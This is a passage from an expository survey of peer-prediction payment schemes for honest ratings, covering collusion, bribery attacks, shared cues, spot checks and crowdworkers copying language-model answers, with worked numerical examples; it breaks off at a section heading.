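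Jurca and Faltings find that payments can make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same fixed strategy, but this costs much more than only making unanimity pay less than honesty. Both approaches become cheaper as the number of reports grows. As in the original method, however, the center must know the prior to set the payments.

### Making honesty pay most

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) classify all the equilibria of peer prediction with two signals, including those in which raters choose their reports at random. They first pick the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. This rules out cases like the one above, where a fifth of dissatisfied buyers flatter the seller and everyone earns more. A further change makes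 honesty pay more than the uninformative equilibria as well. The method requires the center to know the prior and one signal to be more common than the other.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* presents the Disagreement Mechanism, which a center can use without knowing the prior. Each rater gives an answer and a forecast, as in the Bayesian truth serum. The mechanism pays each rater individually for making a forecast similar to those of raters who gave the same answer, and pays the whole group more when raters who gave different answers also make different forecasts. If raters collude, their individual payments lead them to forecast what the others have agreed to say, which reveals the collusion. Their forecasts then become more alike, which lowers everyone's payment.

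The paper measures the difference between two forecasts with the Hellinger divergence, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. When buyers are honest, a satisfied buyer forecasts a 0.71 probability that a peer will report "high" and a dissatisfied buyer forecasts 0.54, which gives a divergence of 0.033. If a fifth of dissatisfied buyers report "high", the forecasts become 0.77 and 0.63 and the divergence falls to 0.024. If everyone always reports "high", the divergence is zero. Garbling the reports can never increase the divergence, for the same reason that it can't increase mutual information.

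The guarantee is strict only against equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy. Raters who coordinate on different strategies might still earn slightly more than honest ones, but the possible gain shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

### Swapping the labels

Even the Disagreement Mechanism pays raters the same if they all swap "high" and "low" in both their answers and their forecasts. The same paper shows that a center that doesn't know the prior can't reliably pay more for honest reports than for swapped ones.

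The argument compares two markets. In the first, 65% of buyers have a good experience and everyone reports honestly. In the second, 65% have a bad experience, all the other probabilities are reversed to match, and everyone swaps the labels "good" and "bad". The center receives the same reports from both markets, so it has to pay the same in both. Honest reports from the second market likewise look the same as swapped reports from the first. A payment rule that rewards honesty more than swapping in the first market would therefore have to reward swapping more in the second.

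The original peer-prediction method avoids this problem because the center knows that "high" is the more common signal. If everyone swaps "high" and "low" in the running example, the average score is −0.76 instead of −0.63. Swapping also isn't an equilibrium, since a dissatisfied buyer can raise her expected score from −0.82 to −0.70 by reporting "low" truthfully. If the two signals were equally common, the center would lose this advantage.

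Raters who all swap "good" and "bad" are less of a worry than raters who all give the same report. They would have to coordinate very closely for no extra pay, and their reports would still contain all their information. A marketplace that knows most purchases go well would soon notice that nearly all its sellers were getting terrible ratings, and could reverse the labels.

### Coalitions of all the raters, and of some

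Raters can reach an uninformative equilibrium without communicating, but they can also plan one together. How much the center can do about such collusion depends on whether all the raters take part, whether they can share money, and whether they agree on a plan before or after seeing their signals.

If all the raters collude and can share money, no payment rule can stop them from choosing the reports that pay the most in total and dividing the money. Under the four-rater payments above, three "lows" and one "high" pay a total of $12, while honest reports pay an average total of $4.56.

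Jurca and Faltings prove that if raters coordinate their reports after the experience, no payment rule can give a rater a strict reason to be honest, even when raters can't share money. Once she knows what the others will report, each of her possible reports earns a fixed sum, so the one that pays more is the same whether her lens was scratched or perfect.

Miller and colleagues point out that balancing the budget limits what a coalition of all the raters can gain. If the payments add up to zero, the raters can't all be paid more by colluding, but they can all avoid the effort of trying the item. If everyone reports "high" without trying it, each gets a net payment of zero, which is also what honest raters expect, and saves effort worth a dollar.

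Miller and colleagues leave open whether some of the raters could profit at the expense of the rest. In the earlier ring of Ana, Ben and Cleo they can. Suppose Ana and Ben agree always to report "high" while Cleo stays honest. The expected payments are:

| Rater | Own score | Score subtracted | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.34 | −0.66 (Ben's) | +0.32 |
| Ben | −0.66 | −0.44 (Cleo's) | −0.22 |
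| Cleo | −0.44 | −0.34 (Ana's) | −0.10 |

Ana and Ben together gain the 0.10 points that Cleo loses. Ana has to compensate Ben for his loss, so the plan fails if they can't share money.

The center can make such plans harder by choosing each reference rater at random after all the reports are in. If Ana and Ben knew that the center would score them against each other, always reporting "high" would earn each of them 0.29 points (about $12) more than honesty. With ten raters, Ana has one chance in nine of being matched with Ben, and her expected gain drops to 0.011 points, or 46 cents.

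In this example, agreeing to report "high" raises the colluders' scores only if the chance that a colluder's reference rater is also colluding exceeds about 8%. Colluders who don't try the item also save effort, so the center has to pay more than the cost of effort to keep the threshold that high. Miller and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns in the reports and having an outside expert check the product when one appears.

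### How many honest raters it takes

Honest raters outside the coalition help the center even if it can't tell which ones they are. But under payments like those in the four-rater table, a single honest rater doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium for the other three, contrary to what Jurca and Faltings claim. If the three always report "low", each faces two "lows" and one honest report. Reporting "low" then earns her either $4 or ten cents, and reporting "high" earns nothing. The three average about $2.60 each, more than twice what honesty pays, and none wants to leave the coalition.

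Their stronger results are for payments that make honest reporting best for each colluder, whatever the other colluders do. In the plumber example, they give payments that achieve this with four customers, two of whom collude. A satisfied colluder expects to earn $1 more by saying so than by lying, whatever her partner reports.

No payments can withstand collusion once colluders make up more than half of the raters, because their reports can then offset whatever the honest raters say. Payments can usually withstand smaller coalitions. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and, for groups of 5 to 25 raters, found payments that withstood the largest coalition within the one-half limit in more than 95% of cases. Protection cost almost nothing against coalitions of less than a third of the raters. Above a third, the cost rose exponentially, and most of the schemes became impractical.

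These calculations assume that the center knows how many raters are colluding. A scheme built to resist six colluders doesn't automatically resist three, although Jurca and Faltings think it will in practice. They also assume that the coalition and the honest raters are separate people making separate observations. (Copies of one language model may give matching reports without any agreement at all, a problem for later.)

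### One rater with several accounts

A person who controls several accounts can collude without having to trust anyone else. She can move money between her accounts for free and choose all their reports after seeing how the purchase went. If the center picks one of her accounts as the reference rater for another, she supplies both the forecast and the outcome used to score it.

Jurca and Faltings show that suitable payments can make a person with several accounts report honestly, even if she controls every report but one. The center counts the "highs" from her accounts, uses the total to forecast the one honest report, and divides a proper score for that forecast among the accounts. This is peer prediction with a single rater who reports a number. Suppose Ana has two accounts and has bought the lens once with each. The forecast probability that the honest rater reports "high" is 0.76 if Ana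 reports two "highs", 0.59 if she reports one, and 0.48 if she reports none. Because the score is proper, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting the true number.

But a person who opens extra accounts usually hasn't made extra purchases. Suppose Ana bought one lens, which arrived scratched, and she reports on it from both accounts. She believes the honest rater will report "high" with probability 0.54, which lies between the forecasts for one "high" and none. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is slightly better if she reports one "high" and one "low" (−0.696) than if she reports two "lows" (−0.697), so the second account's report hides the scratch. If her lens had been perfect, she would have reported two "highs", which counts a single purchase twice.

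Requiring a verified purchase for each report would better match the proof's assumptions but wouldn't make the payments affordable. In Jurca and Faltings's simulations, the cost again rose exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reports, and it was much higher than for colluders who can't share money. If one person controls all the reports, the center has no independent report to compare them with.

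### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers through Facebook refund every reviewer who takes part. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described a cheaper bribe called the "P + epsilon" attack. P is the ordinary reward for agreeing with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. The briber promises to pay P + epsilon to anyone who gives the answer he wants, but only if the majority gives a different one.

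The target is a system that pays raters for agreeing, which economists call output agreement. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that such systems aren't truthful in general. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), they elicit at best common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. Suppose it is common knowledge that a seller has been sending out scratched lenses, so his eleven latest buyers would all report "low". The center pays $1 to each rater who agrees with the majority. The seller promises that if most of the reports turn out to be "low", he will pay $1.10 to each buyer who reported "high".

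| A buyer's report | Most others report "low" | Most others report "high" |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | $1 | $0 |
| "High", without the bribe | $0 | $1 |
| "High", with the bribe | $1.10 | $1 |

With the bribe on offer, "high" is the better report in both columns. If all eleven buyers see this, they report "high", the center pays each of them a dollar, and the seller owes nothing.

The same trick works against peer prediction. A buyer who reports "high" when her peer reports "low" scores 0.476 points less than if she had also reported "low", which is about $20 at $42 a point. If a seller promises to pay her slightly more than this whenever it happens, "high" becomes the better report whatever her peer says. If everyone then reports "high", the seller pays nothing.

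Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium doesn't help either. Under the four-rater payments, the seller can promise anyone who reports "high" slightly more than "low" would have paid her. All four then report "high" and get ten cents each, instead of the $1.14 they would have averaged by being honest, and the seller again pays nothing. The version that pays a lone dissenter does help, because unanimity is no longer an equilibrium and the seller has to pay each rater a little over ten cents to stop her from dissenting. The bribe is still cheap, though, and the center can raise the dissenter's reward only to about 60 cents before a satisfied buyer would rather report "low".

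There are several replies to the attack, and most of them depend on how the system works:

- **Secrecy.** The seller has to know who reported "high" in order to pay them. A marketplace can keep individual reports secret. A system that records votes on a public blockchain can't do so as easily.
- **Credibility.** Buyers have to believe that the seller would pay. He may need to lock up the money in advance, up to $5.50 here, since at most five of the eleven buyers can be in the minority. More raters and larger rewards raise this sum, but he gets it back if the attack succeeds.
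- **Coordination against the briber.** If six buyers report "low" and five report "high", the true answer wins. The six get $1 each from the center and the five get $1.10 each from the seller. None of the eleven can gain by switching, because any one of the six would tip the majority to "high" and still get $1. But everyone would prefer to be among the five, and if just one of the six slips, the seller wins and pays nothing.
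- **Honest raters.** If six of the eleven buyers report what they saw regardless of the money, the majority reports "low" and the seller has to pay everyone who took his offer.

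## Shared cues and the case for spot checks

Raters can agree on something other than quality without being bribed or talking to each other. Most items have features that everyone can see without effort, such as a brand name, an essay's length or a seller's existing star average. If raters report such a cue instead of what they experienced, their reports will often match each other better than honest ones would.

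### When a cue pays more than the truth

Suppose Ana and Ben rate many items, and the center uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which adds points for agreement on the same item and subtracts points for agreement on different items. Half of the items have professional photographs in their listings, which are unrelated to quality. Trying an item takes effort worth $1, and the center pays $25 a point, twice the minimum needed to cover that effort.

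Honest raters score 0.08 per item and earn $2. If both raters instead report "high" for every item with professional photographs and "low" for the rest, they always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different ones. Each then scores 0.5 and earns $12.50 without opening a parcel. Subtracting the agreement on different items removes the reward for always saying "high", but it doesn't remove the reward for this strategy, because these reports vary from item to item just as honest ones do.

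Honesty is still an equilibrium, because the photographs don't help predict an honest peer's report. But if more than about 7% of the other raters base their reports on the photographs, a rater does better by doing the same.

A rater can score higher by copying a cue related to quality than by rating carefully, even when everyone else is honest. Suppose the existing star average correctly identifies whether a seller is good or bad 80% of the time. A rater who copies it scores 0.12 against an honest peer, compared with 0.08 for reporting her own experience, because the average draws on many purchases and she has made only one. Honesty is then no longer an equilibrium. In this example, copying scores higher whenever the average is right more than 70% of the time, and the center pays for information it has already published.

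The center can deal with a cue by sorting the items by it, as it did with badged sellers, but only if it has thought of that cue. Among sellers with the same star average, raters who copy that average all give the same report and score 0. Honest raters still score 0.05, which at $25 a point covers their effort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem has no general solution if the center has only the raters' reports and doesn't know how their signals are related. For example, students grading each other's essays could report either the quality of the argument or the number of spelling mistakes. Suppose the payment rule can elicit either one, and students' impressions of both follow the same probabilities. The rule must then pay the same for both, but counting spelling mistakes takes almost no effort, so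 every student is better off if they all report those. The proof shows only that such cases exist for every rule, so the center may not face one.

### Flat pay with occasional checks

A center can often get a trusted assessment of a few items. A teaching assistant can grade some of the essays, and a marketplace can order from some of the sellers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two methods of using these spot checks. In both, the center checks each report with some probability and pays for a checked report according to how well it agrees with the trusted assessment. For an unchecked report, the rater gets a peer-prediction payment under one method and a fixed sum under the other.

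With the fixed sum, a rater's pay doesn't depend on what other raters do, so she gains nothing by coordinating with them. If p is the probability of a check, honesty is her best strategy whatever the others do as long as

p × (average pay for a careful report when checked − average pay for the best effortless report when checked)

is more than the cost of her effort.

Suppose the trusted assessor in the photograph example always knows whether an item is good, and the center scores checked reports against his assessments by the same rule, again at $25 a point. An honest rater averages 0.2 points, or $5, on a checked item, while a rater who bases his reports on the photographs averages zero. Checking just over 20% of the reports is therefore enough to justify a dollar's worth of effort.

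Using peer prediction on the other 80% does not reduce the number of checks needed. Raters who report the photographs earn $12.50 for each unchecked item, while honest raters earn $2. For honest reporting to pay everyone more than reporting the photographs, the center must check at least 74% of the reports, because the checks must outweigh both the cost of effort and the reward for coordinating.

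Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction never needs fewer checks than flat pay in this comparison, for all the mechanisms they know of that work without a known prior and with as few as three raters. These include correlated agreement and the robust truth serums. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The cue is free, every rater sees the same one, and it is unrelated to quality. It is also spread evenly over the possible answers.
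- The payment for a checked report is fixed in advance, and the center wants to minimise checks, not money. This suits a course that pays in grades or a site that pays in points.
- With peer prediction, honesty must pay every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium.

The last assumption matters most. In the example, honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction even without checks, because a rater who expects honest peers earns $2 for $1 of effort. The center needs the 74% checking rate only if it expects raters to find the equilibrium that pays them best. A center that trusts its raters to start out honest could reasonably prefer peer prediction, though in this example it would be counting on fewer than 7% of them noticing the photographs.

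Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that combines the two approaches differently. It arranges students in layers, and teaching staff check only the top layer. The scheme scores each student in a lower layer against someone in the layer above, who already has a reason to be honest. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentive at the top is strong enough, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

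### What a score is worth in spot checks

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Paul Resnick, a co-inventor of the original method, disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It points out that the number of checks needed depends on the size of the payments. If the center in the example paid $250 a point for checked reports instead of $25, it would need to check only 2% of reports under flat pay. A minimum checking rate therefore means little unless something limits the payments, as a grading scale does.

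They also object that the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove. It applies only if the cue would pay raters more than honesty even when rating takes no effort and nobody checks. Any checking would then make raters honest under flat pay, so peer prediction has no value from the start. Xu and colleagues concede that the theorem could still be a strong criticism of peer prediction, because cues that take little effort to judge are common in practice. People who label the answers of language models, for instance, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

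Their own measure, spot check equivalence, is the share of items that a center with perfect access to the truth would have to check to motivate the same effort as a given score for the same money. A value of 0 means the score is no better than paying at random, and a value of 1 means it is as good as checking everything.

To estimate it, they simulated 50 raters who each rated 50 of 500 items, with five raters per item and four possible answers. Careful raters' error rates came from data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The center ranked the raters by score and paid each according to how many others she beat. For raters putting in 60% of full effort, plain matching and the payment for rare matches did better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated agreement and two measures of mutual information did slightly worse than checking half the items.

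The values were much lower when everyone made little effort, because the center was comparing each rater with other careless raters. More items per rater helped correlated agreement and mutual information, which have to estimate how reports are related, but made no difference to plain matching.

These results don't answer the objection about cues, because the simulated raters who make no effort guess independently of each other. The simulated raters also never misreport what they see. The 60% therefore measures the value of matching when raters have no cue to share. Paying by rank removes part of the problem, because the total prize money is fixed and raters can't increase it by all basing their reports on the photographs. But raters who do this still get the same average pay as honest raters, with less effort.

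### Ratings copied from a language model

A rater who asks a language model for her answers gets a cue for every item with little effort, and other raters who ask the same model will get similar answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study which estimated that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a text summarisation task. Copied ratings are harder to spot than copied summaries because a numerical score has no writing style to check.

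Discarding bad work after paying for it is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor annotations, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. (It doesn't attribute the poor work to language models.)

Zhang, Pang and colleagues treat the model's answer as a cue that the center can look up for itself:

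1. The center asks a language model the same questions that it gave to the raters.
2. It sorts the questions by the model's answer.
3. Within each group, it scores raters by correlated agreement.

If raters copy exactly the answers the center got from the model, all their reports within a group are the same and they score 0. Honest raters still score above 0 if they notice things that the model's answer doesn't reflect. A buyer who has opened the parcel should do well, because a model that has only seen the listing can't know about a scratch on the item. A student grading an essay has a harder time, because the model can read the essay too.

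In practice, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so the center's copy won't match the rater's exactly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues used two sets of real labels to measure how much this matters. One had 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other had 10,461 pairs of model answers that people had compared. They asked each of five language models the same questions three times.

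Before sorting, GPT-4's choices in the comparison data were more closely related to a human labeler's than two experts' choices were to each other. Copying GPT-4 would therefore score higher than expert work under ordinary correlated agreement, even if everyone else were honest. After sorting by a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the experts' choices were more closely related to each other than to GPT-4's. The same held for the other data when the center and the copier used the same model. When they used different models, the copied answers often remained closely related to the human ones. A center that doesn't know which model raters use can score them against several models and keep the lowest score.

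Sorting weakened the connection between copied answers but did not remove it, so the method protects only against simple cheating, in which a rater works honestly on some questions and copies or guesses on the rest. A rater who does the work and then blends her answer with the model's, for example by reporting "toxic" if either answer is "toxic", could still gain. A lazy rater seems unlikely to do this, but a rater with a stake in the answer might.

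To test how well each method detects cheaters, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth guessed at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that a real worker scores higher than a cheater, averaged over many mixes of cheaters. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile across trials.

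| Labels | Plain matching | Correlated agreement | Sorted by the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Sorting makes little difference in the first three rows but a large one in the last, where correlated agreement sometimes ranked cheaters above real workers. The center usually had to ask the model only half of the questions to do better than ordinary correlated agreement. When few raters copy, or each copies a different model, older statistical methods work well because the copiers differ noticeably from the other raters.

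The cheaters were simulated, and some of the supposedly honest workers may have been cheating too. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, whatever people still agree on after sorting may be their shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

### Fair pay and accurate rankings

A center that wants to find its careless raters needs more than payments that are right on average. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, by Burrell and Schoenebeck, points out that a grade that is an A with probability 0.8 and an F with probability 0.2 is not the same as a B. Kong's determinant mechanism is an extreme example. With only four items, it usually pays even an honest rater zero, so the center learns almost nothing about her from a single payment.

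Burrell and Schoenebeck define a mechanism's measurement integrity as its ability to measure the quality of a rater's reports. They tested it by simulating a class of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and generosity, but all reported honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck then compared each student's total payment with how far her grades were from the true ones.

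A very simple rule did best. It penalises a student by the squared distance between her grade and the average of all four grades for that submission. After many assignments, its payments followed the students' accuracy almost perfectly. Most peer-prediction mechanisms did worse than this, and worse even than paying for exact matches. The exceptions were two mutual-information payments that used a statistical model of each grader's generosity and reliability instead of estimating everything from the reports. (The determinant mechanism, with 11 possible grades, needs at least 22 shared items, so without changes it would have paid everyone zero.)

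Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the test on more than 10,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five rules ranked highest.

The simple rule is also easy to exploit. In a second simulation, students could raise their rank by moving each grade halfway toward the expected class average, almost regardless of how many others did the same. A grade moved this way is usually closer to the average of the four, but it reflects less of what the student noticed and more of what the center already knew. If most of the class gave everyone a 10, a student could also gain a lot by doing the same. Of the two payments that use a statistical model, the one based on Shannon's mutual information gave students essentially no average gain from any of the six strategies tested. It ranked students somewhat less accurately than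 the simple rule, but offered the best balance between accuracy and resistance to manipulation.

Accurate rankings also save money. Xu and colleagues prove that, with many raters and normally distributed scores, the mechanisms that measure quality best also respond most to a change in effort. In a contest between two raters, the prize needed to motivate a given effort is inversely proportional to the correlation between score and quality, unless the prize is already so small that it barely compensates for the effort.

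Burrell and Schoenebeck leave shared cues for later work. If most of a class graded essays by length, the simple rule would give some of its lowest scores to the students who had read the essays.

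## Raters with a stake in the rating

So far the lens buyer has had nothing to gain from one answer over another. Now suppose the seller offers her $1 for reporting "high". The center can also treat a rival's interest in a low rating, or the fear of a bad rating in return, as a sum of money that a rater gains by giving a particular report. Witkowski and Parkes mention a less obvious stake, that of a diner who might keep a good experience to herself because she doesn't want the restaurant to get crowded.

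### Outbidding a bribe

Under the logarithmic rule, lying after a "low" lowers the lens buyer's expected score by 0.069 points. For that loss to exceed $1, the center must pay about $14.50 a point. The best and worst scores are 0.90 points apart, so her payment can then vary by about $13. If raters may never owe money, the center must add $18 to every payment, and the average payment is about $8.90.

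These figures grow in proportion to the stake. The Amazon sellers described earlier refund the whole price, and the center would have to pay about $355 per report to outweigh a $40 refund. It doesn't know which buyers were offered a refund, so it has to pay all of them this much, while the seller pays only the buyers he recruits.

Miller and colleagues propose using the same multiplier against outside interests as against laziness. Taken literally, their proof requires a larger multiplier than the lens buyer needs, because it compares an honest rater with one who picks her report before trying the item. That comparison gives the earlier figure of $41.50 a point for each dollar. The lens buyer has opened the parcel anyway, so $14.50 is enough for her. A paid tester could skip the test and still collect the bribe. If the test takes a dollar's worth of effort and the bribe is also a dollar,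 the center must pay about $56 a point. Miller and colleagues add that a multiplier chosen to outweigh a bribe may also lead raters to work harder than the center wants.

All this assumes that the reference rater is honest. If one in ten dissatisfied buyers takes the seller's money whatever the center pays, the others lose less by lying, and the multiplier needed to keep them honest doubles to about $30. If one in five takes it, the buyers have reached the tipping point described earlier, and no multiplier is large enough.

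### The cheapest payments

Scoring rules are a convenient but expensive way to reward honesty. In *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, Jurca and Faltings (2006) use a computer to choose a separate payment for each pair of reports. It finds the payments with the lowest average cost that make honesty more profitable than any lie by more than the rater's stake, cover the effort of reporting and never leave a rater owing money. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that an ordinary laptop solves in a fraction of a second.

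For a $1 stake in reporting "high", the running example gives these payments:

| Rater's report | Peer's report | Logarithmic rule | Cheapest payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | "high" | $13.10 | $1.64 |
| "high" | "low" | $0 | $0 |
| "low" | "high" | $8.98 | $0 |
| "low" | "low" | $6.91 | $4.05 |
| Average if all are honest | | $8.87 | $1.42 |

The cheapest payments only just work, so in practice the center would add a few cents. They reward matching reports, with a larger payment for the rarer match, so all the raters could agree to report "low" and collect $4.05 each. If raters might gain $1 by lying in either direction, the lowest possible average payment rises to $3.13. A $40 refund still requires paying at least $57 per report.

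The plumber example from earlier comes from Jurca and Faltings. A customer gains 6% of the price by calling good work bad, since this may keep the plumber cheap and available. She gains 2% by calling bad work good, because that makes other plumbers look worse and she may get one of them sooner. Reporting costs her 1%. The cheapest payments that keep her honest average 7% of the price, compared with 17% to 22% under the standard scoring rules. If the center can't estimate the stakes, it can fix a budget and find the payments that tolerate the largest stake. With the same 7% budget, these payments keep her honest as long as lying gains her no more than 4.7% of the price.

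Comparing each report with two others instead of one lowers the average payment to 5.5% of the price, and comparing it with three lowers it to 5.2%. Filtering the reports lowers it further, to 2%. The center holds each report until three more have arrived, then decides at random whether to publish it, with a lower chance if the other reports contradict it. It pays the rater either way. The payment can be smaller because raters gain less from a lie that will probably never be published.

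But in this example the filter never publishes a "low" if the next three reports are all "high". That does little harm if the plumber does equally good work for everybody. If he occasionally cheats a customer, the filter will often remove her complaint.

As with raters scored in sequence, a seller's good record makes lying harder to deter. But one more report hardly changes such a seller's reputation, so he has less reason to buy it. Jurca and Faltings say either effect can be larger, depending on the case, and suggest that the center stop collecting reports once buyers' beliefs are precise enough. That would be risky with a seller who might become careless when nobody is rating him.

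### Removing the stake instead

A buyer may also fear that a seller will retaliate with a negative rating. If such a rating costs her $5 in lost opportunities, and sellers retaliate as often as eBay's did against their unhappiest buyers, honesty costs her $2.32 on average. To offset this, the center would have to pay at least $3.29 per report, or about $21 under the logarithmic rule.

The center pays nothing if it instead reveals both ratings at the same time, as Airbnb did, but future customers then get warnings later. Simultaneous ratings also don't protect a buyer who will need the same seller again, because the seller can read her rating afterwards and refuse to serve her. This may partly explain why the changes at Airbnb had such modest effects, though Airbnb's guests rarely return to the same host.

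Anonymity would protect her from that too, as long as the seller can't guess who wrote the report. A seller with three customers a month probably could, though one with hundreds would find it hard. The center can wait until it has enough reports to publish an average, though this adds more delay. It must still know who the raters are so that it can pay them and check that they bought something. Jurca and Faltings point out that this check makes fake customers expensive. A hotel could book its own rooms on the travel site Expedia to review itself, but it would have to pay Expedia's commission each time.

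Miller and colleagues also recommend choosing reviewers at random and recusing those with a conflict of interest. This suits a journal or a grant panel, which can ask somebody else. In a small field, though, the people with conflicts may be the only ones who understand the work. A marketplace has even less choice, because only a seller's customers know how he treated them.

### Sellers who treat buyers differently

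Peer payments work only if one buyer's experience helps to predict another's. This assumption is reasonable for many services. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, give the example of a web service that runs the same program for every request. They contrast it with a barber, who decides how much care to take with each customer. The barber is tempted to rush because the customer pays either way, so one customer's experience may not help to predict another's. Miller and colleagues had the same doubt about rating sellers.

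Suppose the lens seller packs half of his parcels carefully and half carelessly, choosing separately each time. A careful parcel satisfies the buyer with probability 0.85 and a careless one with probability 0.45. Everybody knows this, so every buyer expects a "high" with probability 0.65, as in the running example. But a scratched lens no longer changes the lens buyer's forecast for the next buyer, which stays at 0.65, so stochastic relevance fails.

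Witkowski (2010), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, proves that peer payments are impossible in this situation without a further assumption about what buyers believe. Suitable payments exist exactly when buyers assign a probability above zero and below one to the possibility that the seller is the kind who always takes care, whatever he could gain by cheating. A scratched lens is then weak evidence that he isn't, which makes the next buyer's lens slightly more likely to arrive scratched too.

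The payments can be very large, however. If buyers think there is a 5% chance that the seller always takes care, and that otherwise he takes care half the time, a "low" leads to a forecast of 0.654 and a "high" to one of 0.663. The cheapest payments that outweigh a $1 stake then average $26.60. Witkowski cites a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that buyers will almost surely learn in the long run if a seller sometimes cheats. As they become certain that he does, the cost of honest reports grows without limit.

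His scheme also requires the center to know how often a strategic seller would cheat if all feedback were honest, and buyers to agree on the chance that the seller isn't strategic. The center collects reports from two buyers at a time and publishes them together, so the seller can't react to the first report before serving the second buyer.

A seller can also change over time without treating any particular buyer differently. Jurca and Faltings's work on minimum payments leaves this problem open. In the running example, suppose there is an even chance that the seller's quality is redrawn between two purchases, perhaps because he has hired new staff. The table compares the cases.

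| How the seller behaves | Forecast of a peer's "high" after "low" | After "high" | Lowest average payment for a $1 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality for every buyer | 0.536 | 0.712 | $1.42 |
| Even chance of a change between purchases | 0.593 | 0.681 | $2.71 |
| 5% chance of always taking care, otherwise half the time | 0.654 | 0.663 | $26.60 |
| Takes care half the time, choosing for each buyer | 0.650 | 0.650 | No payment works |

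If the problem is change over time, the center can choose reference raters who dealt with the seller in the same week, which brings the case back toward the first row. A busy seller will have plenty, but a seller with two sales a month may have none. If there is only one, the two buyers can easily work out that the center will compare their ratings.

Choosing raters by date doesn't help if the seller treats two buyers differently on the same day. He might look after large customers and neglect small ones, in which case the center should compare small customers with each other, much as it compared badged sellers. Or he might have only one perfect lens and one scratched lens left to send. If Ana gets the scratched one, Ben gets the perfect one, and a center that doesn't know this would pay her more, on average, for reporting "high".

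### When there is only one witness

Suppose the seller promised Ana a free repair in a private message and then refused to do it. No other buyer was promised this. Ben's experience may be some evidence of the seller's general honesty, but it can't show whether the seller made Ana that promise. The only other person who knows is the seller, and he has the strongest reason to deny it.

Jurca and Faltings nevertheless make use of him, in a mechanism for customers who keep coming back to the same provider:

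1. Before the center asks the customer for feedback, the provider can admit that the service was bad and refund her. The center then records no complaint.
2. If he claims that the service was good, the customer reports whether she agrees.
3. If she disagrees, one of them must be lying, but the center can't tell which. The complaint goes on the provider's record, and the customer pays a small fine.

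The threat of losing the customer keeps the provider honest. In one example, a customer pays $1 for a pizza that costs the shop $0.80 to deliver on time. When the shop sends pizzas out promptly, 99% arrive hot. If one arrives cold, the shop can keep the dollar by insisting that it was fine, but it then loses a customer who brings in an average profit of 19 cents per order. Refunding her is worthwhile only if each order has at least an 84% chance of being followed by another. If the customer is a tourist who will never order again, the shop earns more by delivering cold pizza and denying it.

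The fine discourages justified complaints as well as baseless ones. In a single transaction, a customer always does better to report that all was well. Even with repeat customers, there are other equilibria in which the provider sometimes cheats and the customer stays silent because her alternatives are worse. Jurca and Faltings show that two things limit this cheating. If the customer has good alternatives, the provider can't cheat her often without losing her. She can also complain every time despite the fine, until the provider realises that she will always report a bad delivery and stops cheating her.

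A provider who doesn't depend on repeat business needs another reason to care about complaints. Witkowski (2011), in *Incentive-Compatible Trust Mechanisms*, notes that trust systems usually assume sellers will stay in the market indefinitely and can't replace a ruined account with a new one. Jurca and Faltings describe a deposit that would need neither assumption. Each provider buys a licence to trade, and every complaint destroys part of it. Once nothing is left he must buy another, and if he leaves the market he can sell what remains. Unlike a system that lowers a provider's prices after a complaint, this gives regular customers no discount for complaining falsely. It also doesn't deprive them of a supplier, as a ban would.

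The licence ties up money that a small or new seller may not have. It also gives him a larger stake in each report. If a complaint takes $20 off the value of his licence, he gains by paying a customer anything up to $20 to keep quiet. In the running example, the center would have to pay every rater at least $28 on average to outbid him, which is more than the $20 the complaint costs him.

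## What happened when people were paid by these rules

The calculations so far assume that raters can work out which report pays best, or will believe someone who tells them, and that each rater expects the others to be honest. Researchers have tested these assumptions by paying people under such rules, mostly in online surveys and games with small sums at stake.

### Trick or treat

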